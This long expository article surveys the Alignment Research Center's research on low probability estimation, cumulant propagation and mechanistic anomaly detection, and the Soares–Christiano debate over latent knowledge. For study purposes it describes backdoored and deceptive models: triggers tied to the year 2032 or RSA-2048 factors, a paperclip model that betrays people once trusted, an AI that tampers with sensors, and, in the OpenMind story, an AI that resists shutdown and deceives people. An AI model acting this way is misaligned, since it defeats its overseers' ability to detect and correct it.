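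The whole saving depends on true independence. In an essay also called *Low Probability Estimation*, a former ARC researcher imagines a model that turns dangerous when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each of these shows up in 2 of 10,000 prompts, multiplying gives 8 in a trillion. But people who write unkind prompts may also write untrue ones, and studying the model's weights could not reveal how often they do. ARC accepts this limit and aims to estimate the risk about as well as the model itself could, using whatever connections the weights reflect. The former researcher could not say what this standard meant, even after a year at ARC.

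Hilton explains how the method could help with deceptive alignment, using the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes from its input that the year is 2032. A tester could write fake news from 2032, but a clever model might notice a detail that didn't fit, such as the wrong president. The tester could instead leave such details random. Even if no single document fooled the model, the estimator might find three neurons that each check one detail, and infer that the model would misbehave if all three fired together. Developers could then train the model to lower the probability of misbehaviour without ever having seen any.

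The developers would still have to find a collection of inputs that includes the trigger. An old example from Christiano shows the difficulty. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that nobody knows how to factor, and a model might behave well until its input contains the two factors, which it could easily check by multiplying. Any collection of inputs that people can describe today would contain the right factors with a probability too small for training to use. The former ARC researcher notes that ARC acknowledges the problem and expects to need a more sophisticated method, but has not proposed one.

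ARC first tried low probability estimation on language models in 2024, in experiments that Gabriel Wu and Hilton describe in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used small transformers with one, two and four layers, and fed them words or word fragments chosen independently at random. As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the event that the model ranked a chosen word, such as "tree", as the most likely one to come next. They picked words for which this happened between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Each method could use only as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. Wu and Hilton ran each model a billion times to find the true probabilities.

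The paper compared five methods. Plain sampling was little better than guessing the same number every time, and fitting a bell curve to the model's internal values also did poorly. Quadratic logit decomposition, which did better, splits the model's final internal state on each input into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This turns n real inputs into n² imaginary ones, and a sorting trick makes it possible to count the rare cases without going through all n².

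The other two methods did best. Both used importance sampling, which draws inputs that are more likely to produce the rare word and then corrects for having favoured them. The method closest to ARC's ideas beat plain sampling but lost to both of these. This was a fairly weak test of explaining a model from its weights, since that method used only the last layer and started from ordinary samples. Still, the former ARC researcher is right to call it a negative result for ARC's methods. Hilton and his colleagues went back to simpler networks, hoping to find the best possible method there first.

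### Random networks

The Alignment Research Center began with a problem in geometry: given some random directions in a space with many dimensions, how often is a further random direction within 90 degrees of all of them? In 2025 it reported that it could match sampling on this problem by taking the directions one at a time and keeping a polynomial approximation of the answer so far. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes the general pattern, which is to do one step of the calculation exactly, simplify the result before it gets too big, and repeat.

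ARC's best result so far applies the same pattern to a multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the simplest kinds of network. Each layer multiplies a list of n numbers by a grid of n × n weights and then applies a fixed function to each number. The usual function, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, take one particular network with random weights and estimate its average output when the inputs follow a bell curve. (The first author is Wilson Wu, one of ARC's researchers, not Gabriel Wu.)

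Their method is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarize a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. The method works through the network like this:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and all the other cumulants are 0.
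2. At each grid of weights, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones.
3. At each ReLU, approximate the function with a polynomial and use it to estimate the cumulants that come out. Keep only those up to some order K.
4. After the last layer, report the estimated average.

Suppose a neuron multiplies two independent standard normal inputs by 3 and 4 and adds the results. The sum is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. After the ReLU, the mean is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. We can calculate this from the weights without running the neuron. But the output is no longer normally distributed, since it is zero half the time, and it may be correlated with the outputs of other neurons that share its inputs. The calculation for later layers therefore requires the higher cumulants.

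The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on which terms one drops. In a wide network, the covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so leaving out its higher powers causes little error. A neuron's variance doesn't shrink as n grows, so leaving out its higher powers causes an error that doesn't shrink either. Wu and colleagues separately treat cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once, and for odd K they also track one extra number from the next order. When they removed these two adjustments, making the network wider no longer improved the estimate.

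Running the network on one input takes about n² multiplications per layer. To get an average squared error of about ε², plain (or "Monte Carlo") sampling needs 1/ε² inputs, so its total cost is proportional to

n²/ε²

For the best version of cumulant propagation, the cost is proportional to

n/ε²

which is lower by a factor of n. Wu and colleagues proved this for networks with a fixed number of layers, as the width grows, when ε² is at most about 1/n². The proof covers only polynomial functions between the layers, so it leaves out ReLU, though they expect it to extend.

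They tested the method on ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide. With two hidden layers, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers it was roughly 10 to 100 times smaller, but with eight it was larger than that of sampling at the highest order they tried. When the two are compared by running time instead, the method often does worse than sampling, because nobody has optimized the code for real hardware.

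The results on rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the network so that it output 1 only when a value exceeded 3, and estimated how often this happened. They gave their method about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than 1 in 5,695. Their method had a typical error of under 30 percent for events 100 times rarer than that threshold, and it beat every other method they tried until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than the threshold. The former ARC researcher's complaint that ARC had only weak results on low probabilities predates this work and no longer holds for wide random networks.

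Researchers had been sending averages and variances through networks in this way since at least 1999, and ARC had described cumulant propagation in 2022. Wu and colleagues extended the method to higher orders for wide random networks, and their analysis of the error showed them which terms to keep.

*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) methods break down as networks get deeper. The challenge invites anyone to improve on them, with at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds. The networks in Phase 1 were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the public write-ups, reports that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to an unstable 1.3 at 32. A simpler method that tracked only averages and covariances had about 40 times the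 squared error of plain sampling.

The best published entries all ran inputs through the network, though they often used calculations from the weights to decide where to concentrate their effort. ARC had expected the best possible method to avoid sampling. That expectation may still be right, because the teams at the top of the leaderboard didn't publish their methods, and the MSP only requires that a good estimator exist. But random networks should be the easy case, and so far no published method handles the deep ones. The networks in Phase 2, which had a deadline of 17 October 2026, are wider and shallower, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

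Trained networks are harder for a different reason. Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because their low-order cumulants contain most of the relevant information, but training can make a particular high-order cumulant important, and the method would drop it. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result so far to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so if researchers could also update an estimate correctly after each step of training, they could follow a network to the end of training. ARC expects the update step to be much harder. By late 2025 it had partial results for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights was trained.

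### The plan for a trained model

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center set out how these pieces might fit together to align a powerful AI. Mike Winer, who wrote the account, speaks for himself and not for ARC as a whole. The plan has four steps, and they are at very different stages:

1. Watch the training and detect structure as gradient descent adds it to the weights. No general method for this exists, and ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example.
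2. Turn this structure into advice that improves a mechanistic estimator. ARC has ideas about what the advice should look like, but no working method beyond the partial results for networks with a trained last layer.
3. Combine the estimator with a description of the inputs, and estimate the probability of a catastrophe. This works for wide, fairly shallow random networks whose inputs follow a bell curve.
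4. Adjust the weights to make that probability smaller. ARC has done this kind of training only on a toy problem, in which a network 8 neurons wide learned to imitate a random one 16 neurons wide. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

The plan also needs a precise statement of what the model should do, which ARC has hardly worked on. It could also make use of mechanistic anomaly detection, but ARC has mostly put that aside for now.

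For the second step, ARC's best guess is that the advice should be a compressed description of the weights. For AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, a very short program describes the whole network, because the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random numbers it used determine every weight. But running that short program means repeating all the training. The advice might therefore consist of a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. It might instead describe a more structured kind of randomness from which the trained weights look like a typical draw. Cumulant propagation, or something like it, might then work again.

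The third step also has a problem, because a real chatbot's inputs don't follow a bell curve. Nobody can work out from first principles how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice. Winer's account for the Alignment Research Center allows sampling here, because training has shaped the model to look good to people and may have shaped it to fool them, but nothing has shaped users' questions for that purpose. Researchers could therefore learn about the inputs from examples and still insist on reasoning about the model.

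In simple cases this already beats plain sampling. Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 and an unknown average, which is really 1, and the task is to estimate the average of x² from T examples. Squaring each example and averaging the results gives an expected squared error of 6/T. Estimating the average of x, squaring it and adding 1 reduces the error to about 4/T. But this depends on knowing beforehand that the inputs follow a bell curve. ARC has spent very little time on real data, where the hard part would be finding a description of the inputs that includes the connections between rare conditions.

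## Detecting abnormal mechanisms instead of defining deception

Low probability estimation needs a test that recognizes a catastrophic output. Nobody has such a test for a theft that leaves a perfect picture of the diamond on the screen, because that output looks exactly like a good one. ARC proposed mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) for cases like this and turned to it after the ELK contest. MAD looks for outputs that look good but that a model produced for an unusual reason.

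Mark Xu, who developed the idea with Christiano, compared it to quality control when he spoke to Filan in 2023. A factory that doesn't know every way a widget can be bad can still measure each one and reject any that is far from the average, as long as the average widget is good. MAD would do the same with a model's reasoning, even when everything people can measure about its behaviour looks fine. If deception always involves unusual reasoning, MAD could detect it without anyone having to define deception first.

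### The normal reason for the picture

The Alignment Research Center's 2022 post applies the idea to the vault roughly like this:

1. Collect reference cases in which the predictor forecasts that the camera will show the diamond, and in which people are sure that the diamond really stays in the vault.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights and the inputs, of why it makes this forecast.
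3. When the predictor forecasts a diamond in a new case, check whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast.
4. If it doesn't, throw out the plan.

The forecast needs an explanation because it is so specific. Millions of pixels have to form a diamond, several cameras have to show it consistently from different angles, and it has to stay the same from one frame to the next. ARC wants an explanation of how these particular weights produce the picture, without appealing to the fact that training made the predictor match reality. The explanation will differ between predictors, since one might treat objects as basic things that last, while another might track light bouncing off atoms.

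If it tracks light and atoms, the explanation is that the camera keeps picking up light from an unchanging arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but the arrangement of atoms changes, so the explanation no longer applies. It also fails if the robber feeds the camera a false picture, because the camera is no longer picking up light from the pedestal.

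Even an atom-for-atom replica wouldn't pass. The atoms in a diamond normally stay where they are because small disturbances can't dislodge them. Here the disturbance was enormous, and someone had engineered it to leave everything looking the same.

ARC suspects that nobody can steal the diamond and still have it appear on the screen for the normal reason. If some action did achieve this, ARC adds, one could plausibly define that action as not stealing the diamond. One reader complained that this made the approach unfalsifiable, and a researcher at ARC answered that it could fail in many ways. There might be no suitable notion of explanation, or no efficient way to find explanations, or the detector might flag far too many harmless cases. This is a good answer because the approach fails if nobody can build the detector, however "normal" is defined.

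### Two causes of the same signal

ARC also describes an example small enough to follow completely. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that change in steps according to fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern of live cells that reappears every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally. ARC imagines a 100 by 100 grid with sensors at positions (25, 25) and (75, 75), and a model that predicts when each sensor will detect a live cell.

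In every reference case where the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled from one to the other. The sensors are 50 cells apart along the diagonal, and the glider needs four steps for each cell:

50 × 4 = 200

Now someone sends in two gliders from the edge of the grid, timed so that one hits the first sensor and the other hits the second 200 steps later. The model predicts the same signals, but the distance between the sensors no longer explains the delay, which would have been 190 steps if the second glider had arrived ten steps earlier. Someone who wanted a glider to make the whole trip can reject this plan, even though the grid contains no goals or deception.

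Ordinary anomaly detection might miss the trick, because there is nothing odd about a grid with two gliders in it. MAD depends on how the model handles an input, so it could also pass a very strange input that the model handles in the usual way. Let f(x) be a number that depends on the model's output for input x, such as 1 when it forecasts the 200-step delay and 0 when it doesn't. For a new input x*, the quantity to explain is

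f(x*) − E[f]

where E[f] is the average of f over the reference cases. ARC wants to know how much of this difference comes from the mechanisms that make f vary in the reference cases, and how much from something new.

### A model that waits for its chance

ARC hopes to catch deceptive alignment in the same way. Suppose developers train a model to predict videos, but it ends up wanting as many paperclips as possible. It predicts accurately during training because it expects not to survive otherwise. Once people rely on it, it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion that would let it make more paperclips.

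The model uses the same knowledge and planning ability in the reference cases and during the rebellion. In the reference cases, it always chooses to be accurate, so its predictions vary only with its beliefs about the videos. During the rebellion, they vary with what it is trying to make people believe, so an explanation of how its predictions follow from its beliefs about the videos won't account for the false predictions.

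Filan put a harder case to Xu. A model is trained until day 40. Each day it checks whether it is day 50, behaves well if it isn't, and tries to take over if it is. Xu replied that any explanation of the model's good behaviour has to include the fact that the check always gives the same result. On day 50 the result changes, and developers could flag that change without knowing what the model was about to do.

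They could then take the model offline, work out how it should have behaved, and retrain it on that case. ARC admits that this may not be enough if even a short shutdown would be disastrous, or if nobody can tell what the right behaviour was. A reader worried that retraining would select for models that don't set off the detector. ARC replied that a model that learns quickly would soon stop trying to take over. But it could also learn to plot in ways that look normal, and Christiano has since argued that penalties for cheating sometimes have this effect.

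### Which mechanisms a detector may leave out

A real explanation would contain many mechanisms, perhaps thousands, and nobody would have labelled the bad ones. Tampering might even be among them, because people can't be certain that it never happened in the reference cases. ARC's solution is to choose a number ε that is larger than the share of reference cases in which anything bad could have produced the picture. Suppose mechanism k accounts for a share p_k of the cases. A set S of mechanisms could then be the complete set of good ones if

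sum of p_k over S ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N)

The detector flags a new case if any such set fails to account for it. Here is an invented example with three mechanisms and an ε of 1 percent:

| Why the diamond appears on screen | Share of reference cases | Share the other two explain | New case of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | 10% | Accepted |
| A trap stops the robber | 9.9% | 90.1% | Accepted |
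| The robber tampers with the camera | 0.1% | 99.9% | Flagged |

Tampering is the only mechanism that an explanation can leave out and still account for 99 percent of the reference cases, so the detector flags only tampering, without anyone having labeled it as bad. But this result depends entirely on how common each mechanism is. If 2 percent of the reference cases had involved unnoticed tampering, the detector would not flag it. It would also flag a good trap if traps had been needed in only half a percent of the cases.

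So the developers still have to judge how clean their reference cases are. Xu couldn't say exactly how they would do this with a capable AI that might already be fooling the sensors. He suggested starting from a network with random weights, which can't carry out any coherent plan. One could then check whether a trained model keeps the diamond on screen for the same reason as the random one.

### Anomalies that do no harm

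A detector that flags anything new will also flag harmless things. For example, a model that has only seen dates up to 2023 will eventually see a date in 2024, and the detector may not distinguish this from the day 50 check.

Xu thought this was manageable as long as the world doesn't change. If a model has handled a million cases without a betrayal, it probably doesn't betray people much more often than once in a million cases. Harmless surprises should be about equally rare, so people can look into each one and add its mechanism to the list of normal ones.

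This works only if there aren't too many rare mechanisms. ARC gives the example of a diamond that stays put for any of a billion different reasons, all equally common. With a million reference cases, at least 99.9 percent of new cases would involve a reason the detector had never seen. Xu answered that models generalize. A network that has learned to add will use the same procedure on numbers larger than any it has seen, and this should count as the same mechanism.

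Deciding what should count as the same mechanism is harder when the world does change. If a meteor is heading for Earth, people will want an AI to do something unprecedented about it, but not to use the distraction to start a rebellion, which would also be unprecedented. In the vault, a detector whose reference cases include no robbers might flag a clever trap as readily as a fake picture.

David Matolcsi, whose doubts about low probability estimation came up in the previous section, thinks such false alarms would be constant. He worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and then criticized its research in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a sequence of posts that ARC announced on its own blog. He imagines a robber who sends a swarm of tiny robots to carry off the diamond, and an AI that builds its own swarm and shoots them down, so that the diamond falls back into place. He finds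 it hard to believe that any detector could classify this as normal and still classify tampering as abnormal.

Matolcsi also expected an alarm whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill. His colleagues thought only something stranger would trigger one. He admitted that the disagreement might not be meaningful, since nobody had an algorithm whose alarms they could argue about. One of ARC's researchers, replying to the sequence, listed false alarms among the objections that worried them most. Christiano still thought ARC could deal with them.

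### Letting the diamond be safe for any reason

ARC's proposed fix is to be less strict about why the diamond is safe. In Xu's words, the diamond should appear on camera "for the normal reason", but it can be there "for any reason". An AI may protect it by building a wall or by a method never used before, as long as the cameras then work as they always have. Similarly, if nothing has ever cured a particular cancer, a new drug can't cure it for the normal reason, but a cured patient can still look healthy for the normal reason.

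With only one sensor, a detector can't separate the diamond's safety from everything else that leads to a good reading. ARC therefore adds a pressure plate under the diamond. Suppose that the diamond is there in half the reference cases. The camera and the plate each give a good reading half the time. If they were independent, both would do so in

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

of the cases. In fact they do so in half of them, because both readings depend on the diamond. The detector can use this agreement to pick out the diamond without anyone having to define "diamond".

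Xu illustrates this with five levers, each of which costs a dollar to pull. Pulling the first three together builds a wall that stops the robber. The fourth makes the camera show a diamond, and the fifth makes the plate register one. A search for the cheapest plan will therefore select the fourth and fifth levers, which cost two dollars, instead of the wall, which costs three.

For each plan, the detector searches for a set of mechanisms that explains nearly all the reference cases and each of the two readings in the new case, but does not explain why those readings agree. If it finds such a set, it flags the plan.

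- With the wall, the set has to include the fact that the diamond is safe, since nothing else would explain either reading. It also has to include the fact that a safe diamond makes both sensors give good readings together, because this explains nearly all the reference cases. The agreement then follows, so the detector accepts the plan.
- With the fourth and fifth levers, each lever explains one reading. In the reference cases the two sensors almost never went wrong together, so the set can leave out the possibility that they do. The agreement then remains unexplained, and the detector flags the plan.

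The trick works because this kind of tampering consists of separate acts. Matolcsi thought the idea was clever and explained it by imagining that part of a plan is deleted. If you delete half the steps of an honest defence, the thief may get the diamond, but the sensors will all show that it has gone. Doing the same to a deception may leave the camera showing a diamond while the plate registers nothing.

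Filan objected that if an AI is very good at getting what it wants, "it wanted both sensors to show a diamond" explains both readings at once. Xu answered that an explanation has to include how the AI changed each sensor, but he called this area confusing. Matolcsi made a similar point about an AI that hires people, or builds another AI, to do the tampering. That plan has a single step, so deleting it removes the whole deception rather than half of it.

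In 2026 someone who had just returned to ARC, evidently Christiano, replied that this was a problem for the AI as well. The AI couldn't be sure that a new AI it built would do what it wanted, and ARC doesn't promise that an aligned AI will succeed in aligning its successors. This reply is reasonable for an honest AI that builds a bad successor by mistake, but it doesn't explain how a detector would recognize an AI that hires somebody to deceive its owners.

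The method can also make the opposite error and flag an honest plan as tampering. Suppose the robber attacks every sensor and the AI defends each one separately. If you delete half of this defence, the robber gets to some of the sensors, and their disagreement triggers a false alarm. According to Matolcsi, ARC recognized this weakness but had no solution.

### When the plotting is part of the normal reason

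The paperclip model was already plotting in every reference case. It gave good predictions because of its plan, so any explanation must include the plan, however small ε is. ARC argues that the betrayal would still look different from the reference cases, because the model makes a different decision or a check gives a new result.

Matolcsi doubts this. In broad terms, the model betrays people for the same reason it used to help them, which is to gain the most power in the long run, so the detector would flag nothing unusual. A narrower description of the model's reasons would make the betrayal count as new, but it would also make many harmless decisions count as new. Matolcsi never understood why ARC believed some level of detail had to avoid both problems. He added that the model might already have been doing small harmful things that nobody noticed, in which case the betrayal wouldn't be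 entirely new.

A reply to the sequence argued that a good method for finding explanations should at least reveal a deceptive model's plan. A language model memorizes that "Obama" follows "Barack", so an explanation can take this as a basic fact. But a deceptive model works out that behaving well serves its plan, rather than memorizing "behave well". If explanations take as basic only what the model learned as basic, they have to derive the good behaviour from the plan.

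Matolcsi accepted that training finds compact ways of predicting data, but didn't see why a similar search for explanations would account for a plot that made no difference to the model's performance. Even if the explanation did include the plot, somebody would still have to decide whether carrying it out counts as a new mechanism.

ARC often avoided this question by working on an easier problem. Suppose developers have a slow, trusted model and a fast, untrusted one. An anomaly is then a case where their answers would differ. The detector has to flag these cases about as quickly as the fast model runs, so it can't run the slow one to check.

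Matolcsi thought that even this was probably hopeless in the worst case. The slow model might play chess by examining every possible continuation to the end of the game, and the fast one might be a strong neural network. They would often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine matching the network's calculations to steps in that search. If he is right, a perfectly clear definition of an anomaly wouldn't be enough to make MAD work.

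### Different mechanisms that may be impossible to tell apart

Two mechanisms might also be clearly different without there being any affordable way to find out which one is at work. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* looks for examples of this in number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. It picks a random whole number a smaller than n and checks whether

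aⁿ ≡ a (mod n)

which means that aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes, and almost every other number soon fails. But a few numbers that aren't prime, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every a.

The smallest Carmichael number is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. If p is a prime that doesn't divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For 3, 11 and 17, the exponent p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So if a shares no factor with 561, a^560 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by each of the three primes, and therefore also when divided by 561. This coincidence among its factors is why 561 passes the Fermat test, whereas a prime passes because it has no smaller factors.

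ARC compares primes to happy people, the Fermat test to the sensors, and Carmichael numbers to tampering. Suppose someone uses an AI to find a large number that passes the test and has some property that is rare among primes but common among other numbers. The AI may well return a Carmichael number. If the Fermat test were the only primality test anyone had, they couldn't tell that the number wasn't prime.

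In this case a better test exists. The Rabin–Miller test also looks at smaller powers. When divided by 561, both 2^560 and 2^280 leave a remainder of 1, but 2^140 leaves 67. Since

67² = 4489 = 8 × 561 + 1

The number 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. If 561 were prime, the only square roots of 1 would be 1 and −1, so 561 can't be prime. But the Fermat test gives no reason to look for square roots. People knew the Fermat test for a long time before anyone found a fast test without this weakness, in the 1970s. Gradient descent might similarly find a predictor without finding the extra calculation that exposes tampering.

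ARC hoped that any two sufficiently different mechanisms can be distinguished efficiently. It knew of no clear counterexample, but found this only slightly reassuring, because it is hard to find a counterexample to a claim nobody can state precisely. It guessed there was perhaps a 20 percent chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

If it is false, other methods besides MAD are affected. In the ELK game, the builder kept looking for a way to make training prefer the honest reporter. But if no feasible computation can recognize tampering, an honest reporter can't recognize it either, and no choice of labels or penalties will help. People who study the network's internals would face the same obstacle.

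ARC discusses some alternatives to MAD. Developers could protect the sensors so well that doing the job honestly is always easier than faking it. Or they could protect them just well enough that nobody could fool them by accident, and then look for signs that an AI was "trying" to. They could also define what it means for an AI to "know" that it is tampering, and check that their AI understands its situation well enough to know. MAD would make it unnecessary to define "trying" and "know", but if it fails, ARC may have to define them.

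### What still needs a definition

For the diamond, MAD avoids defining deception. People choose reference cases by inspecting the vault rather than the model's internals, and they can do this in easy cases where nobody is clever enough to fool them. They don't need to know whether the model is plotting. In Filan's example it is plotting in every reference case, and Xu's detector still catches it, as long as it hasn't yet done anything terrible.

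But without a definition of deception, whether a betrayal is flagged depends largely on what counts as one mechanism. "It does whatever brings it power" and "it reports what it believes" can both be true descriptions of the paperclip model during training. The betrayal is normal under the first, broader description but abnormal under the second. People who already know about the plot will naturally pick the second. A detector needs a rule that picks it without that knowledge and doesn't also flag the arrival of 2024 as abnormal.

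This might still be progress. A rule about mechanisms would apply to gliders and prime numbers as well as to plots, so researchers could test it on problems where everyone agrees on the answer. They have no such test cases for "intends to deceive". Some researchers have built detectors without such a rule, and EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports that its detectors work well on some tasks. But ARC wants a method that also works in the worst case, and for that it needs the rule.

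In 2023 Xu thought the most likely outcome was that none of this would work, but that if MAD worked at all, it would probably handle both deceptive alignment and the vault. Three years later, Mike Winer listed MAD as optional in his account for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He believes that it would solve deceptive alignment and stop models from cheating to get high scores. But he reports that nobody has stated this hope as a precise mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". He can't explain how MAD would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either, though many of his colleagues still think it is possible.

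ARC has mostly put MAD aside while it tries to explain why models perform well. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano writes that he still expects explanations to help developers train models on the causes of what they observe, so that a good picture would count only if it had the right cause. He and his colleagues haven't worked out the details recently, because he thinks the main obstacle will probably be finding explanations.

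## Does the latent-knowledge programme avoid the hard part of alignment?

Suppose ARC found a reporter that always answered honestly about the diamond, or a detector that caught every theft. Soares argued in 2022 that methods like these would probably stop working just as the AI became dangerous. He described this event, the "sharp left turn", in his June post *A central AI alignment problem*. A month later, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, he assessed whether about a dozen research plans deal with it. He put ELK among those that assume the problem away or hope to avoid it.

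### Why alignment might fail as abilities spread

Soares expects that some team will eventually train an AI that does well in fields far removed from its training. It might master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less by itself. It probably wouldn't need training on its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without evolution having selected them for rocket engineering.

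Soares's "sharp left turn" is the point at which an AI's intelligence becomes general enough to be dangerous, as it is in humans but not in chimpanzees. He thinks an AI could reach that point by rewriting its own code, but it wouldn't have to. Humans, for example, left the other animals far behind without being able to redesign their brains.

He expects the AI's alignment to prove shallow at the same moment, and his main reason is again the example of evolution. People now understand genes, but hardly anyone wants to rewire their brain so that they eat only when it helps them reproduce. Someone watching apes, which knew nothing about genes, might have hoped that they would start to act for the sake of their genes once they were clever enough to understand what genes were.

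Soares tells a similar story about an imaginary company called OpenMind, which trains an AI in many video games and simulations until it learns to pursue whatever goal the operators describe in English. The AI lets certain characters remove it from a game, doesn't strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and gives correct answers to moral questions. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities spread far beyond its training. Its training not to fool itself into thinking that bad situations are unlikely carries over, but its training to let operators shut it down doesn't. The AI starts to resist shutdown and to deceive people when that is useful.

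The two lessons differ because almost any task rewards accurate beliefs. Soares compares this to arithmetic, where the same simple rules apply whenever people pool their apples and divide them up. Many kinds of training therefore push an AI towards the same good habits of thought, which he calls an attractor well. But these habits leave open what the AI is trying to achieve. One way to picture this is to write its choice of action as

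a* = argmax E[U(outcome) | a]

The AI takes the action with the highest expected value of U, its measure of how good an outcome is. Nearly every task rewards better predictions and a better search for actions, whatever U is. Soares sees no comparable pressure moving U towards what people want. Because of instrumental convergence, better thinking also tends to weaken a trained willingness to shut down.

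### Three objections to ELK

Soares discussed ELK through an invented conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher. He said he used an "Imaginary Ryan" because Christiano had been on vacation when Soares last tried to understand ELK. He also warned that he had probably misunderstood or oversimplified the plans of the researchers he imagined. One reader wrote that they would be embarrassed to publish criticism of paraphrases instead of quotations. Another thought that checking every part of such a broad review would have taken too much effort.

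In the imaginary version, developers train a reporter alongside the AI, and the reporter reveals when the AI starts to think about deceiving people. A third system uses this to bring out the bad behaviour so that gradient descent can remove it. The hope is that a process able to create an intelligence can also decode it. ARC's report mostly concerned getting honest answers about things like diamonds, but Soares's objections would apply to either version.

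He doubted that the AI's new abilities would all come from gradient descent. Most of what modern people can do comes from culture and textbooks, and very little from recent genetic changes. If an AI also picked up its most important abilities by itself, developers might not be able to remove the resulting bad behaviour quickly by adjusting the weights.

The AI might also develop concepts that the reporter can't interpret. Soares imagines scientists who scan mammals' brains throughout evolution. They have decoded the visual cortex, so they know roughly what each animal is picturing. They also see that the animals eat out of hunger, and they plan to correct this once a species is clever enough to understand genes. Then one species suddenly invents an internal language and begins to think about topology, and the scientists' tools for reading mental images are little use for reading these new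 thoughts.

If the reporter does keep up, it has to interpret an alien and probably very messy mind. Soares thinks this would take a lot of ability, perhaps so much that only an AI that had already taken the sharp left turn could do it. Developers would then have to keep the reporter honest through its own sharp left turn. He considers this harder than building an AI that reliably fills the universe with diamonds, which he says nobody knows how to do either. Diamond, as carbon atoms in a particular lattice, is easier to define than honesty, which depends on what the operators believe, what an AI may leave out, and which ways of translating its alien concepts would count as manipulation.

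### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered in a long comment on Soares's post. ARC never meant to train a reporter once and hope that it would keep up. Its plan is closer to a proof by induction:

1. Start with a model with weights θ₀ and a reporter R₀ that is honest about it.
2. Let gradient descent take one step, which changes the weights from θₜ to θₜ₊₁.
3. Starting from Rₜ, find a reporter Rₜ₊₁ that is honest about the new model.

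The scientists in the brain-scanning story would have to update their tools with every generation, so a species couldn't move from pictures to topology without their noticing. The claim that the AI's concepts might develop beyond what the reporter can interpret seemed to Christiano to mean only that ELK might have no solution, which ARC already knew. ARC's counterexample to training a series of reporters had also shown that small steps don't guarantee success.

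He also rejected the idea that the reporter is a second mind that has to decode the first, since the reporter is part of the same network. This is a good answer to the worry that the reporter would need enormous abilities. It does less to show that the reporter would be honest, since a human simulator would also be part of that network.

Soares's doubt about gradient descent is harder to answer with the three steps. What the model knows depends on both θ and s, where s is everything the model has read, written and worked out since its last update. The steps follow changes in θ, but s can change a great deal while θ stays the same.

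Christiano replied that ARC already tests its ideas against AIs that do well far outside their training. Its researchers write down ways this could happen and ask whether the reporter would still work. For example, the AI might have a causal model that holds in new situations, make much longer deductions from valid premises, or keep learning by trial and error after release.

A long deduction needn't be a problem for a reporter, as long as the reporter can keep translating new terms while the weights stay fixed. Suppose a model introduces thirty new terms, defining the first by using an old term twice and each later one by using the previous new term twice. Written out in full, the last definition contains the old term 2³⁰ times, which is more than a billion. A reporter that first looked at the end couldn't feasibly expand that definition, but one that followed along could translate each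 term as it came up, which takes only thirty translations.

Christiano listed four sources of new abilities that he found more troubling:

- The AI might run its own search for good hypotheses or plans. Gradient descent would then have to teach the AI to align that search. Training would have to reward this, and the aligned search would have to be about as easy to learn as an unaligned one. Christiano thought ARC's methods would provide the reward if they worked at all, but he couldn't say much yet about how easy the search would be to learn.
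- Patterns of thought inside the network might compete, and those that gained influence might take over even though nothing had predicted that they would be useful. A large enough network might have this problem before any training, within a single calculation. One remedy would be a deliberate search powerful enough to find whatever this competition could find. Christiano called this tough, but not obviously impossible.
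- The AI might work out better ways to think. If it is aligned so far, Christiano expects it to choose ways that keep it aligned. If people had cared about the amount of human DNA in the universe, they would have tried to build a culture that increased it.
- The AI might mean well and still invent an algorithm with a new alignment problem, just as people may build AIs that turn against them. Christiano thinks of such an AI much as he thinks of future generations, who will face problems that people today can only help them prepare for.

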